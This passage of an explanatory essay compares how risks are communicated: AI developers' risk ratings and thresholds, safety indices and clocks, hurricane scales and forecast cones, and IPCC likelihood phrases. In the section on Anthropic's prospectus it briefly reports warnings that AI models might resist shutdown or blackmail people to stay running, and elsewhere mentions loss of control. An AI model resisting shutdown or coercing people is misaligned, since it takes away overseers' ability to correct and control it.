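Anthropic rates an existing model, whereas Hubinger was estimating what all developers might build by 2036 and said that the risk from present models was low. A rating can also cover a narrower event than it seems to. Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, covered only the model's own actions that might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded harm that people cause on purpose, and described the remaining risk as "very low but not negligible".

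Low risks can add up. Suppose the world's developers released one powerful model a month for ten years, and each model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. Most people would call that chance low, but the chance of at least one catastrophe from the 120 models would be about 11 per cent. Neither Anthropic nor Hubinger has made this calculation, and Hubinger is worried about much more capable systems, not a long run of similar ones. The example still shows that someone could believe both statements without contradiction, even if models never became more dangerous.

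Anthropic said "low" about Opus 5.5 and Hubinger said "more than 10 per cent" about future models, so the two statements do not conflict.

### A threshold reached in one document and not in another

In November Anthropic appeared to contradict itself within two days. Its policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model can meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it if AI helps to double the pace of progress. In the card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it told potential investors that the company had met the threshold.

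Both can be true, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The policy applies if Anthropic does "observe or expect" the doubling. The card is about one model, while the statement to investors rests on what the company expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner sees good reason to count expectations, because by the time a benchmark reveals faster progress, the research behind it is over, and a safety decision that waits for the benchmark comes too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic has withheld some of those as commercially sensitive.

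The case also shows that a yes-or-no threshold can leave out useful information. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought it plausible that the company had passed 2 by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. For the November card, thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic could not confidently rule out 2 and should have treated the threshold as met. Reporting "1.88, and possibly over 2" would give readers more information than "not met", and would leave them less surprised by "met" the following day.

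### Comparing the two companies

It is natural to set the newest ratings from the two companies side by side.

| Hazard dimension | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High | CB-2 not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Second tier not reached |
| AI that speeds up AI research | High | Not met by this model; met on expected progress |
| Misalignment | No level | "Low" |

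We can't tell from the ratings in the second row whether OpenAI's model is more dangerous to computer systems than Anthropic's, although they make it look far more dangerous. OpenAI's Critical level requires one of two abilities. Anthropic's second tier, as quoted by thezvi, requires a model to run cyber operations completely and autonomously, developing new methods of attack and adapting to keep its foothold. A model that was very good at finding flaws but poor at staying hidden could be Critical at OpenAI and below the second tier at Anthropic.

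The companies also choose their own tests, run most of them on their own models and judge the results themselves. Even if both companies gave their models the same level, the models might not be equally dangerous. A fair comparison would need the same testers to give both models the same tasks under the same conditions.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review in which the research institute's centre for AI security compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent the cards were and how far others could verify them, but did not evaluate the models. A card that is transparent to specialists may still be hard for the public to understand.

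### The risks that Anthropic described to investors

Anthropic had a different reason to describe its risks in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Two days after Hubinger's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would handle the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover risk factors, and that the company wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

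That is stronger language than "low", but it isn't a higher estimate. A prospectus lists things that could go wrong for shareholders, and Anthropic's puts the possible end of humanity in the same list as losing key staff and local opposition to data centres. Many of its warnings about AI end with harm to Anthropic's business. For example, an accident with a competitor's model could damage the whole industry's reputation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports warnings that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. It quotes Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, pointing out that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

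Anthropic's prospectus separates the hazards but does not rate them, and its length is a poor guide to how worried the company is. Critics have read it in opposite ways. David Hsu, a business professor quoted by CBS News, thought Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger considerably. Both readings are possible because the prospectus gives no probabilities.

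### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, gives a broader, government-sponsored account of the risks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel that over 30 countries and international bodies had nominated. The report groups risks by how harm comes about. *Misuse* is the use of AI to do harm, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Malfunctions* are failures of the AI itself, from unreliable answers to loss of control. *Systemic risks* come from widespread use and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

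A single developer category can include risks that the government report separates. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, that is misuse if a criminal told it to and a malfunction if nobody did. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating applies to both because it measures the ability to carry out such attacks. The government report's categories are more useful for choosing a remedy, since policing criminals will not stop an agent that acts on its own.

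The experts gave no overall probability of disaster. For each risk, they described the evidence, its gaps and where specialists disagree. On loss of control, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones, and reported that experts differ widely on its likelihood. Omitting a single figure avoids the false agreement that a median can suggest, but it also leaves readers without a sense of scale, because "experts disagree" would be equally true if estimates ran from 1 to 2 per cent or from 0.01 to 99 per cent.

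### A grade for companies and a clock for the world

Some organisations instead combine many judgements into a composite score. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades. The institute hopes that public comparison will push them to improve. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of independent reviewers graded seven companies in six areas, using 33 indicators. The overall grade is the average of the six areas, weighted equally.

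Anthropic came first with a C+. It got A- for both governance and information sharing, B- for current harms, C+ for assessing risks, C for its safety framework and D for existential safety, meaning its preparations for controlling AI at least as capable as people. On the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1, these grades average about 2.6 when weighted equally. If existential safety counted for half of the total and the other five areas shared the rest equally, the average would fall to about 1.9, roughly a C. Neither weighting is wrong. Equal weights may suit a customer who wants to know whether a company generally behaves responsibly, but they make it harder to see a low grade for preventing the worst outcome.

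The Index also grades companies' conduct rather than the danger their models pose, so the C+ is not a rating of how safe Claude is. A careful company with a very powerful model might earn a better grade than a careless company with a weak model and still be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The AI Safety Clock, from the Swiss business school IMD, has one reading for the whole world. Midnight stands for AI of at least human ability that operates beyond human control. IMD set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight at its launch in September 2024, and a year later it stood at 20. IMD considers how sophisticated AI has become, how independently it acts, how far it can affect the physical world, and how it is regulated. It presents the clock as a way to raise awareness.

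IMD's clock is easy to remember and its direction is clear, but its minutes don't measure time or probability. A move from 29 to 20 minutes does not mean that midnight will come in about two years, or that the risk has risen by a third. The reading can also stay the same while its components change, like the total for the chemical plant and the arsenic wells. This could happen if AI agents became much more independent in the same year as governments introduced strict new rules. Meteorologists calculate a hurricane's category from its wind speed, which other people can measure, but nobody can independently measure the minutes left on IMD's clock.

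## Hurricane warnings: one category or three hazards

A hurricane's category is a headline figure based on a sound measurement, but it can badly mislead people about the danger they face. The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale now sorts hurricanes into five categories using only their maximum sustained wind, the highest wind speed averaged over a minute. Category 1 starts at 74 miles per hour, according to the Met Office's *Measuring tropical cyclones*. The US National Hurricane Center introduced the scale in the early 1970s. Wehner and Kossin (2024) explain in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* that the original version also took account of the storm's central air pressure and its *storm surge*, the seawater that a storm drives ashore.

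### What kills people in hurricanes

Wind causes a small share of hurricane deaths. In *New data from the past ten years reveal increased prominence of freshwater floods* (2023), National Hurricane Center director Brennan and coauthors Brown and Pope compared the main causes of direct deaths in the United States over two periods. Direct deaths are those caused by the storm's own forces, so they exclude, for example, people poisoned by generator fumes during a power cut.

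| Cause of direct deaths | 1963–2012 | 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | 49% | 11% |
| Freshwater flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |

The share of deaths from surge may have fallen partly because warnings improved, since the Center introduced surge maps in 2014 and a dedicated surge warning in 2017. It could also be luck. *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* (Muller, Idzik and colleagues, 2026) attributes 36 per cent of deaths between 1963 and 2024 to freshwater flooding and 33 per cent to surge. But surge killed more than one person in only 3 per cent of the storms, compared with 10 per cent for freshwater flooding. Because surge deaths are concentrated in a few storms, a decade with few surge deaths is weak evidence about the next decade.

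A storm's category can fall while people are still in great danger. Hurricane Harvey was a Category 4 storm in Texas in 2017, according to *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*. *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones* (Bloemendaal et al., 2021) reports that Harvey was a tropical storm, too weak for any category, when it flooded the Houston area with more than 1.5 metres of rain. Freshwater flooding in Texas caused 65 of Harvey's 68 direct deaths.

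People use the category to decide whether to leave. Hurricane Sally came ashore in 2020 as a Category 2 storm and dropped about 30 inches of rain. Some residents told researchers afterwards that they usually evacuated only for Category 3 and above. Many said the rain had surprised them and felt the category had misled them.

### Three grades and a rule for combining them

Bloemendaal and colleagues proposed replacing the Saffir-Simpson scale with the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which grades wind, storm surge and rain separately, each from 1 to 5. The wind grades are the same as the Saffir-Simpson categories. Forecasters also work out an overall category from the three grades.

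The overall category is never lower than the highest of the three grades. If two hazards share a grade of 3 or more, the overall category is at least one higher than that grade, so a storm with 3 for wind, 3 for surge and 1 for rain is a Category 4. The maximum is Category 6, which a storm reaches with two 5s, or with one 5 and two 4s.

Hurricane Florence was only a Category 1 storm when it came ashore in 2018, but it killed 55 people and is mostly remembered for its freshwater flooding. In *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025) created a comparable imaginary storm called Nu. This table shows Nu above four of their other scenarios, with each hazard's grade in brackets.

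| Storm | Wind | Surge | Rain | Saffir-Simpson | New scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nu | 85 mph (1) | 10 feet (4) | 31 inches (5) | 1 | 5 |
| Psi | 120 mph (3) | 4 feet (1) | 31 inches (5) | 3 | 5 |
| Rho | 145 mph (4) | 20 feet (5) | 8 inches (1) | 4 | 5 |
| Theta | 145 mph (4) | 20 feet (5) | 31 inches (5) | 4 | 6 |
| Tau | 120 mph (3) | 8 feet (2) | 8 inches (1) | 3 | 3 |

On the Saffir-Simpson scale, Nu is a Category 1 because its wind is only 85 miles per hour. On the new scale, its highest grade is a 5 for rain, so its overall category is at least 5. It has only one 4 alongside the 5, which is not enough for a 6, so it stays at 5. Theta has the same rain but twice the surge, which gives it two 5s and an overall 6.

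The overall category is a composite score, but it starts from the highest grade, whereas the Future of Life Institute averages grades to score AI companies. An average would give Nu 3.3 and make its extreme rain look moderate. But Psi and Rho are both Category 5, although one threatens people mainly with rain and the other with the sea. Residents can tell which only from the separate grades.

The new scale also gives many storms a higher category than people are used to, and never a lower one. Of the hurricanes that came ashore between 1996 and 2018, 30 per cent would have kept their category, 39 per cent would have gone up by one, 22 per cent by two and 9 per cent by three or more. Bloemendaal and colleagues found in earlier work that the new categories matched the damage from past storms better. People might still start to discount high categories if they became common.

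### A trial with 4,000 coastal residents

Mol and colleagues tested whether the new scale helped people understand a warning. They recruited 4,000 people online from US states exposed to hurricanes and randomly assigned them to warnings that used one scale or the other. One of the researchers, Bloemendaal, had helped design the new scale, but the team registered its hypotheses and methods in advance, which limited its freedom to pick favourable results.

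Each participant read warnings about ten imaginary storms approaching an imaginary "Home City". Every warning gave the wind speed, the rainfall in inches and the storm surge in feet. One group also saw the storm's Saffir-Simpson category, while the other saw the new overall category and a grade after each number. Some warnings had a graphic as well as text, which made no significant difference to people's plans to evacuate. After each warning, participants named the storm's main hazard, rated how risky it would be to stay, said how likely they were to leave, and chose precautions such as sandbags.

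People who saw the new scale identified the main hazard in an average of 3.7 of the ten storms, compared with 1.3 for people who saw the Saffir-Simpson scale. Wind was the main hazard in two of the storms, so someone who answered "wind" every time would have scored 2. The Saffir-Simpson group scored lower than that, even though every warning included the rain and surge figures. The figures were apparently not enough for people who didn't know whether 8 inches of rain was a lot.

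A score of 3.7 out of ten is still poor. Many people in both groups got none or one right, while many in the new-scale group got all ten, so the average describes few people well. Scores were low partly because the marking allowed only one correct answer, even for storms with two equally serious hazards. When Mol and colleagues marked more leniently, the average across both groups rose from 2.5 to 5, and the new-scale group still scored clearly higher.

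The effect on people's intentions was smaller and more complicated. The next table shows their average answers on a five-point scale, where 5 means "very likely to go".

| Storms | Saffir-Simpson | New scale | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four storms rated at least two categories higher on the new scale | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.11 to 0.23 higher |
| Two storms with the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.32 to 0.48 lower |

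For the four storms, the difference is equivalent to about one person in six moving one step up the scale. For the other two, where no difference was expected, it is equivalent to about two in five moving one step down. The researchers suggest that 8 feet of surge sounds frightening by itself but less so with "Category 2" after it.

Whether this was an improvement depends on who ought to leave, and the trial had no standard for the right decision in each case. One of the two storms, Tau, had winds of 120 miles per hour, and some people who decided to stay because its surge was only a 2 could have made a serious mistake. Mol and colleagues conclude that people make "better informed and more appropriate decisions" with the new scale. Their results support "better informed" strongly and "more appropriate" less well. The researchers want further study of the reduced willingness to leave before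 a Category 3 storm, since many people treat that category as the point at which to go.

The results for precautions were mixed too. The two groups were about equally likely to choose to protect their windows. The new-scale group chose sandbags slightly more often for the four storms, but the difference did not meet the strict statistical standard the team had set in advance. After the researchers accounted for other differences, people who named rain as the main hazard were about 15 percentage points more likely to choose sandbags than others. This fits the idea that knowing the hazard helps people choose the right precaution, though more careful people might be more likely both to identify the hazard and to choose sandbags. All of these choices were intentions about imaginary storms, and real evacuations also depend on money, transport and somewhere to go.

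The trial doesn't show whether a warning would work better without an overall category, because the new scale keeps one beside the separate grades. For the four storms, people shown the new scale saw both a higher overall category and three extra grades, and either might have made them more willing to leave. Separating the two effects would require another group who saw only the three grades.

### The forecast cone

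The category describes how strong a storm is, but people also want to know where it will go. Since 2002 the National Hurricane Center has published a map showing the "cone of uncertainty", a white shape that is narrow at the storm's present position and widens along its expected path.

To draw a hurricane's forecast cone, forecasters mark where they expect the centre of the storm to be in 12 hours, 24 hours and so on up to five days, and draw a circle around each point. Each circle is just large enough to have contained the storm's actual centre in two-thirds of forecasts over the previous five years. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle's radius is 25 nautical miles at 12 hours and 200 at five days, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*.

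The cone widens because forecasters are less sure where the storm's centre will be on later days, and it would widen even if the storm were shrinking. At any given time, there is about a one-in-three chance that the centre will be outside the cone's circle for that time. Wind, rain and surge can also cause damage far from the centre, so a town outside the cone can flood even when the forecast is perfect.

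Many people read the map differently. Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, showed a cone to 2,847 Florida residents and asked true-or-false questions. Forty-four per cent thought they could tell the storm's size from the map. Forty-eight per cent thought the cone showed every possible path of the storm's centre, and the same share thought it meant that no damage was predicted outside it.

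Those percentages are hard to interpret because some of the wrong answers were probably guesses rather than firm beliefs, and someone who guesses gets a true-or-false question wrong half the time. Only 18 per cent answered all four questions about the cone correctly, and about 6 per cent would have done so by guessing alone. Even so, the survey gives little reason to think most people understood the map, and its respondents were more educated than Floridians in general.

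Experiments give better evidence about which parts of the graphic mislead viewers. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) showed students either a cone or a set of lines, each showing one possible track. Some students had to choose, from a row of circles, how wide the storm would be when it reached an oil rig marked with a red dot. The results suggested that viewers of the cone took its growing width as information about the storm's size. In the researchers' computer model of visual attention, the cone's border and centre line were the features most likely to catch the eye.

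An earlier experiment by Ruginski and colleagues, summarised by Padilla and colleagues, helps to separate the effects of the centre line and the widening outline. Participants estimated the damage at different places along the storm's path. One group saw a normal cone, another saw one without a centre line, and a third saw one whose colour faded as the probability fell. All three groups expected more damage on the centre of the path at a later time than at an earlier one. People who saw a bundle of tracks instead expected less damage at the later time. Removing the centre line did not correct the misunderstanding, so the widening outline is the more likely cause.

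The centre line, in effect a central estimate drawn on a map, may cause a different mistake. In *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (2007), Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues studied the 2004 hurricane season through interviews, newspapers and 962 public comments on the graphic. They suspected that the thin black line and the sharp outline made the forecast look more certain than it was, and that people who lived away from the line, or just beyond the edge, thought they were safe. Their evidence was exploratory, and they did not claim that the graphic had caused anyone to stay at home.

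In two further experiments, however, Padilla and colleagues found that when a map shows many tracks, viewers may give too much weight to a single line that crosses the place they are judging. A family whose house lies under one of the lines might panic while neighbours in nearly the same danger relax. Journalists interviewed for *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) discussed displays of as many as 1,000 simulated paths, as well as maps that use colour to show each area's chance of hurricane-force winds.

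### Recent changes to the official graphics

For the 2026 season, the National Hurricane Center added watches and warnings for inland areas to the standard cone. A watch means dangerous conditions are possible, and a warning means they are expected. The Center also shaded the whole five-day cone uniformly. The older version had dots over the later part, and 58 per cent of respondents to Evans and colleagues' survey thought the dots showed the storm at its largest.

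Researchers in Florida and Georgia compared the inland version with the older cone (Florida State University, *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas*). People who saw the inland version were better at identifying areas under a watch, but no better at identifying areas under a warning. They did not feel more at risk or plan to take more precautions.

The Atlantic cone is also about 4 to 8 per cent smaller in 2026 than in 2025 at most forecast times, because recent forecasts have been more accurate. Anyone who reads the cone as the danger zone might wrongly think that hurricanes now threaten fewer places.

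The National Hurricane Center is testing a second cone beside the standard one. It replaces the circles with ellipses, which account separately for errors in the storm's speed and direction. *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* explains that the storm's centre should stay within each ellipse 90 per cent of the time, instead of two-thirds. The centre would therefore hit fewer people outside the cone. But the new cone is still a widening white shape that shows only where the centre may go, so it could produce the same misreadings.

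The Center handles storm surge differently. For each place, its flooding map shows the depth of water that has a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded, which the Center describes as a "reasonable worst-case scenario". A resident who looks up their street therefore sees a bad outcome rather than the most likely one. This suits a hazard that kills most of its victims in a few extreme storms. It also suits the decision whether to evacuate, because an unnecessary night in a hotel does far less harm than staying in a house that floods. The map applies to one place at a time, so adding up the flooded streets would exaggerate the likely damage to a whole city.

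### What carries over to AI

A trial of hurricane warnings gives some support to the idea of a risk profile for AI. Separate grades for each hazard helped people identify the main one, even when everyone had the underlying measurements. Anthropic's figure of 15 working days for reproducing a team's biological research is as hard for a lay reader to judge as "8 inches of rain". But the trial also showed that a low grade can make people less worried than the raw number would, so a company that turned its test results into low-sounding grades might reassure readers more than the evidence justified.

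AI is much harder to grade, however. Hurricanes occur every year, so forecasters can calculate the width of the cone from five years of forecast errors, and Bloemendaal and colleagues could check their categories against the damage from past storms. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no such record. Independent observers can also measure wind, rain and surge in agreed units, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use different definitions and tests for AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

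An overall grade also makes more sense for a storm than for AI risk. Wind, surge and rain come from the same event, reach a town within days of each other, and bear on the same urgent decision of whether to leave. An AI-assisted cyberattack and an AI-assisted epidemic could happen years apart in different countries and call for different precautions.

Residents can also act on a hurricane warning by driving inland, filling sandbags or covering their windows, and researchers can ask whether a format makes these actions more likely. Companies and governments control most of the precautions against AI catastrophes, so a member of the public who understood a risk profile perfectly might be able to do little more than vote, write to a representative or choose different software. An experiment on AI warnings could still measure understanding much as the hurricane trial did, but it would have no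 obvious equivalent of the question about leaving home.

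## Climate reports: likelihood words, risk diagrams and high-end sea level

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has to describe changes that may take decades or centuries. Its reports use a fixed set of phrases for probabilities and a second scale for the strength of the evidence. They also include a diagram that rates several kinds of climate risk separately. Psychologists have tested the phrases on thousands of readers, and the results matter to anyone who describes a risk as "low" or "unlikely".

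### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC gives each of its likelihood words a numerical range. *ClimateX*, a 2023 study of whether language models can judge how confident climate scientists are, reproduces the words and their ranges from the Sixth Assessment Report, the panel's most recent full review.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
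| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The scale is also too coarse for many tail outcomes. The expert panel's 0.3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would count as "exceptionally unlikely", but so would one chance in a million. If Hubinger meant a little over 10 per cent in his estimate of human extinction, the scale would call extinction "unlikely", the same category as a 30 per cent chance of rain.

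The second scale, for *confidence*, has five levels from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by considering how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, from a Canadian report that uses the IPCC's scales, explains that evidence is generally strongest when several independent lines of good research agree.

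Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how well founded a judgement is. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that somebody has flipped and covered. The probability of heads is a half. But if the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, and stating "a half" more carefully would not remove that doubt. "Low confidence" therefore means that the evidence is weak or conflicting, and the outcome could still be quite probable. Geoffrey Hinton conveyed both likelihood and confidence when he stated a p(doom) but called such estimates wild guesses.

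Some statements have a confidence level but no likelihood. For example, the panel has medium confidence that the global temperature last stayed at least 2.5°C above its late-nineteenth-century level over three million years ago. Such statements can be hard to interpret. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that".

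### How readers translate the phrases

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether the public understands the likelihood phrases. At the University of Illinois, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences, most of them taken word for word from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they moved a slider to the probability they thought its authors had in mind. Some saw only the phrase, some could also open the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range printed in the sentence.

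Without a printed range, the median answer was 33 per cent for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". With one, the medians fell to 24 per cent for "unlikely", which is inside the IPCC's range, and 17 per cent for "very unlikely", which is still too high. People did better with "very likely", for which the median rose from 86 to 90 per cent. But a quarter of the volunteers interpreted "very likely" as less than 70 per cent in a sentence about past temperatures.

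The wording of some sentences may have contributed to the errors. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who missed the double negative could easily have given a high number. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so awkward wording probably doesn't explain the whole result.

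The team then repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and received almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences and either could consult the IPCC's table separately or saw the range printed beside each phrase. Budescu (2016) summarised the results in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for a meeting of the panel. The table shows how often people's estimates fell inside the intended range.

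| Phrase | Intended range | Table available separately | Range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every country, people's estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC had intended. Most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives averages from his research of 62 per cent for "very likely" and 41 per cent for "very unlikely". These averages are 21 points apart, while the IPCC means the two phrases to be at least 80 points apart.

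Part of this pull towards the middle may come from careless answers. Somebody who misreads "very unlikely" has much more room to err upwards than downwards, so random mistakes would raise the average. Such mistakes could not easily explain the 2009 medians, though, because a few extreme answers hardly affect a median.

Printing the range roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme phrases, but more than 60 per cent of those estimates were still wrong, even though the answer was in the sentence. Some participants may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of the authors'. The format of the ranges may also have confused people. In an experiment reported in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), people's readings were less drawn to the middle when they saw both ends of a range, such as "0–33%", than when they saw only "<33%".

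Wintle and colleagues also ran a version of the test with 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports. The ranges on the intelligence agencies' scale don't overlap, and "very unlikely", for example, means 5 to 20 per cent. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the reports' writers could have meant, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. If someone answered 1 to 15 per cent for "very unlikely", the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53 per cent.

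The average overlap was 32 per cent for people who saw only the phrases and 66 per cent for people who also saw the range in brackets. A link to a table raised it to only 39 per cent, and a box that appeared when people pointed at the phrase raised it to 40. About half the participants never used the link or the box, although the researchers had drawn their attention to them. The overlap measure is strict, since an answer of 10 to 15 per cent for "very unlikely" scores only 33 per cent even though it is entirely within the official range. On a simpler measure, the share of best estimates that fell within the range rose from 59 per cent with phrases alone to 82 per cent with brackets.

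These volunteers had signed up for news of a research project and may have been unusually attentive. Still, the two teams used different subjects, scales and measures, and both found that printing the range next to the word helped much more than putting it in a table elsewhere. An AI developer that rates a risk "low" could easily do the same if it was willing to commit to a range.

Budescu wants the IPCC to go further and change the ranges to match ordinary usage. His team derived new boundaries from American participants' answers and tested them on British and Australian participants. About 40 per cent of interpretations fit the new boundaries, compared with 26 per cent for the official ones. But people use "very unlikely" so broadly that matching ordinary usage would leave fewer words for rare events. Wintle and colleagues point out that organisations that often deal with them may need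 to reserve some words for probabilities at or below 5 per cent, or even 1 per cent. For heavy-tailed risks, reserving those words seems more important than making the vocabulary feel natural, especially if a number appears next to each phrase.

Specialists also disagree about what likelihood words mean. Of 19 professional avalanche forecasters in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, ten took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. A 10 per cent chance of setting off an avalanche is high for someone about to ski down the slope, so the forecasters may have been judging whether the danger was acceptable as well as how probable it was. The meaning of "low" could shift in the same way if the outcome is a catastrophe. In *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment on how the IPCC's phrases affect decisions, people interpreted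 the phrases so differently that the researchers focused their analysis on those who had understood them as intended.

### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

All these tests asked people to turn a phrase into a number, but two phrases can produce the same number and still leave different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues showed this in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), which reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. They compared "unlikely", which the IPCC recommends, with phrases such as "there is a small possibility". The table gives the results of an experiment with 481 British residents.

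| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability people took it to mean | 24% | 19% |
| Completed the sentence with a reason against the event | 97% | 20% |
| Thought a scientist who used it disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |
| Applied it to a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

For the last row, participants looked at a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, then picked an amount that fitted the phrase. Most people who saw "unlikely" picked an amount that no model had predicted. People who answered every question about the graph correctly did the same, so misreading the graph doesn't fully explain the result. When scientists call a very large rise "unlikely", they mean that some of their models produce it, but readers may imagine a rise that none of the models produce.

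In another experiment, 802 people read a statement from the IPCC about global warming reaching 3°C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 agreed. The average estimate was 42 when the IPCC called this outcome "unlikely" and 59 when it gave it "a small probability". Some participants may have been estimating how many scientists expected 3°C of warming, in which case a lower number would be sensible after reading "unlikely". But people who read "a 10–33% probability" gave an average of 62, close to the answer for "a small probability". If the numerical range is the clearest statement of what the IPCC means, "a small probability" conveys that meaning better than "unlikely".

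It is less clear whether the wording changes how worried people are. In the experiment about 3°C, concern was almost the same whichever version people read. In a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" produced more concern than "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that measured a choice, though only in a computer game. Players were less willing to evacuate if they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than if they read that it had "a small probability".

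Press coverage went further than the evidence when Euronews (2025) reported that the IPCC's choice of words might be "eroding" public trust in science. The experiments measured how people judged single statements, not whether reading such statements for years reduces trust in scientists. Juanchich and colleagues still recommend "unlikely" for claims that readers should set aside, such as the claim that current climate change is natural.

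### The burning embers diagram

The IPCC also has a way of presenting several kinds of risk together. In 2001 it published a chart with five vertical bars that change colour as global temperature rises, which people soon nicknamed the "burning embers". It is a risk profile, and its five bars represent what the panel calls *reasons for concern*:

- **Unique and threatened systems**, such as coral reefs and the communities that depend on them.
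- **Extreme weather events**, such as heatwaves and floods.
- **Distribution of impacts**, meaning harm that falls much more heavily on some groups than on others.
- **Global aggregate impacts**, such as total economic damage or worldwide loss of species.
- **Large-scale singular events**, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

In the current version, a bar is white where scientists cannot detect an effect of climate change and yellow where they can detect one and attribute it to warming. It is red where the effects are severe and widespread, and purple where severe effects are also hard to reverse or adapt to. The colours blend because the panel is unsure exactly where each level begins.

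Groups of IPCC authors choose the colours by judgement, not by a formula. They review the research, then estimate the temperatures at which each change in risk level starts and finishes, and rate their confidence in it. For the Sixth Assessment Report they used a procedure based on the Delphi method, as the MIT survey of AI risks did. They concluded that the risk to unique and threatened systems becomes very high at about 1.5°C of warming, with a range from 1.2 to 2°C. They put the change to very high risk from large-scale singular events between 2.5 and 4°C, with low confidence.

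The reliance on judgement has caused disputes. The panel left an updated diagram out of its 2007 report after some governments objected, and the scientists who made it published it in a journal two years later. Later scientists made the procedure more formal and recorded the reasons for each judgement, so critics can now see which studies it was based on. The boundaries between colours still depend on opinions about how much harm counts as "severe".

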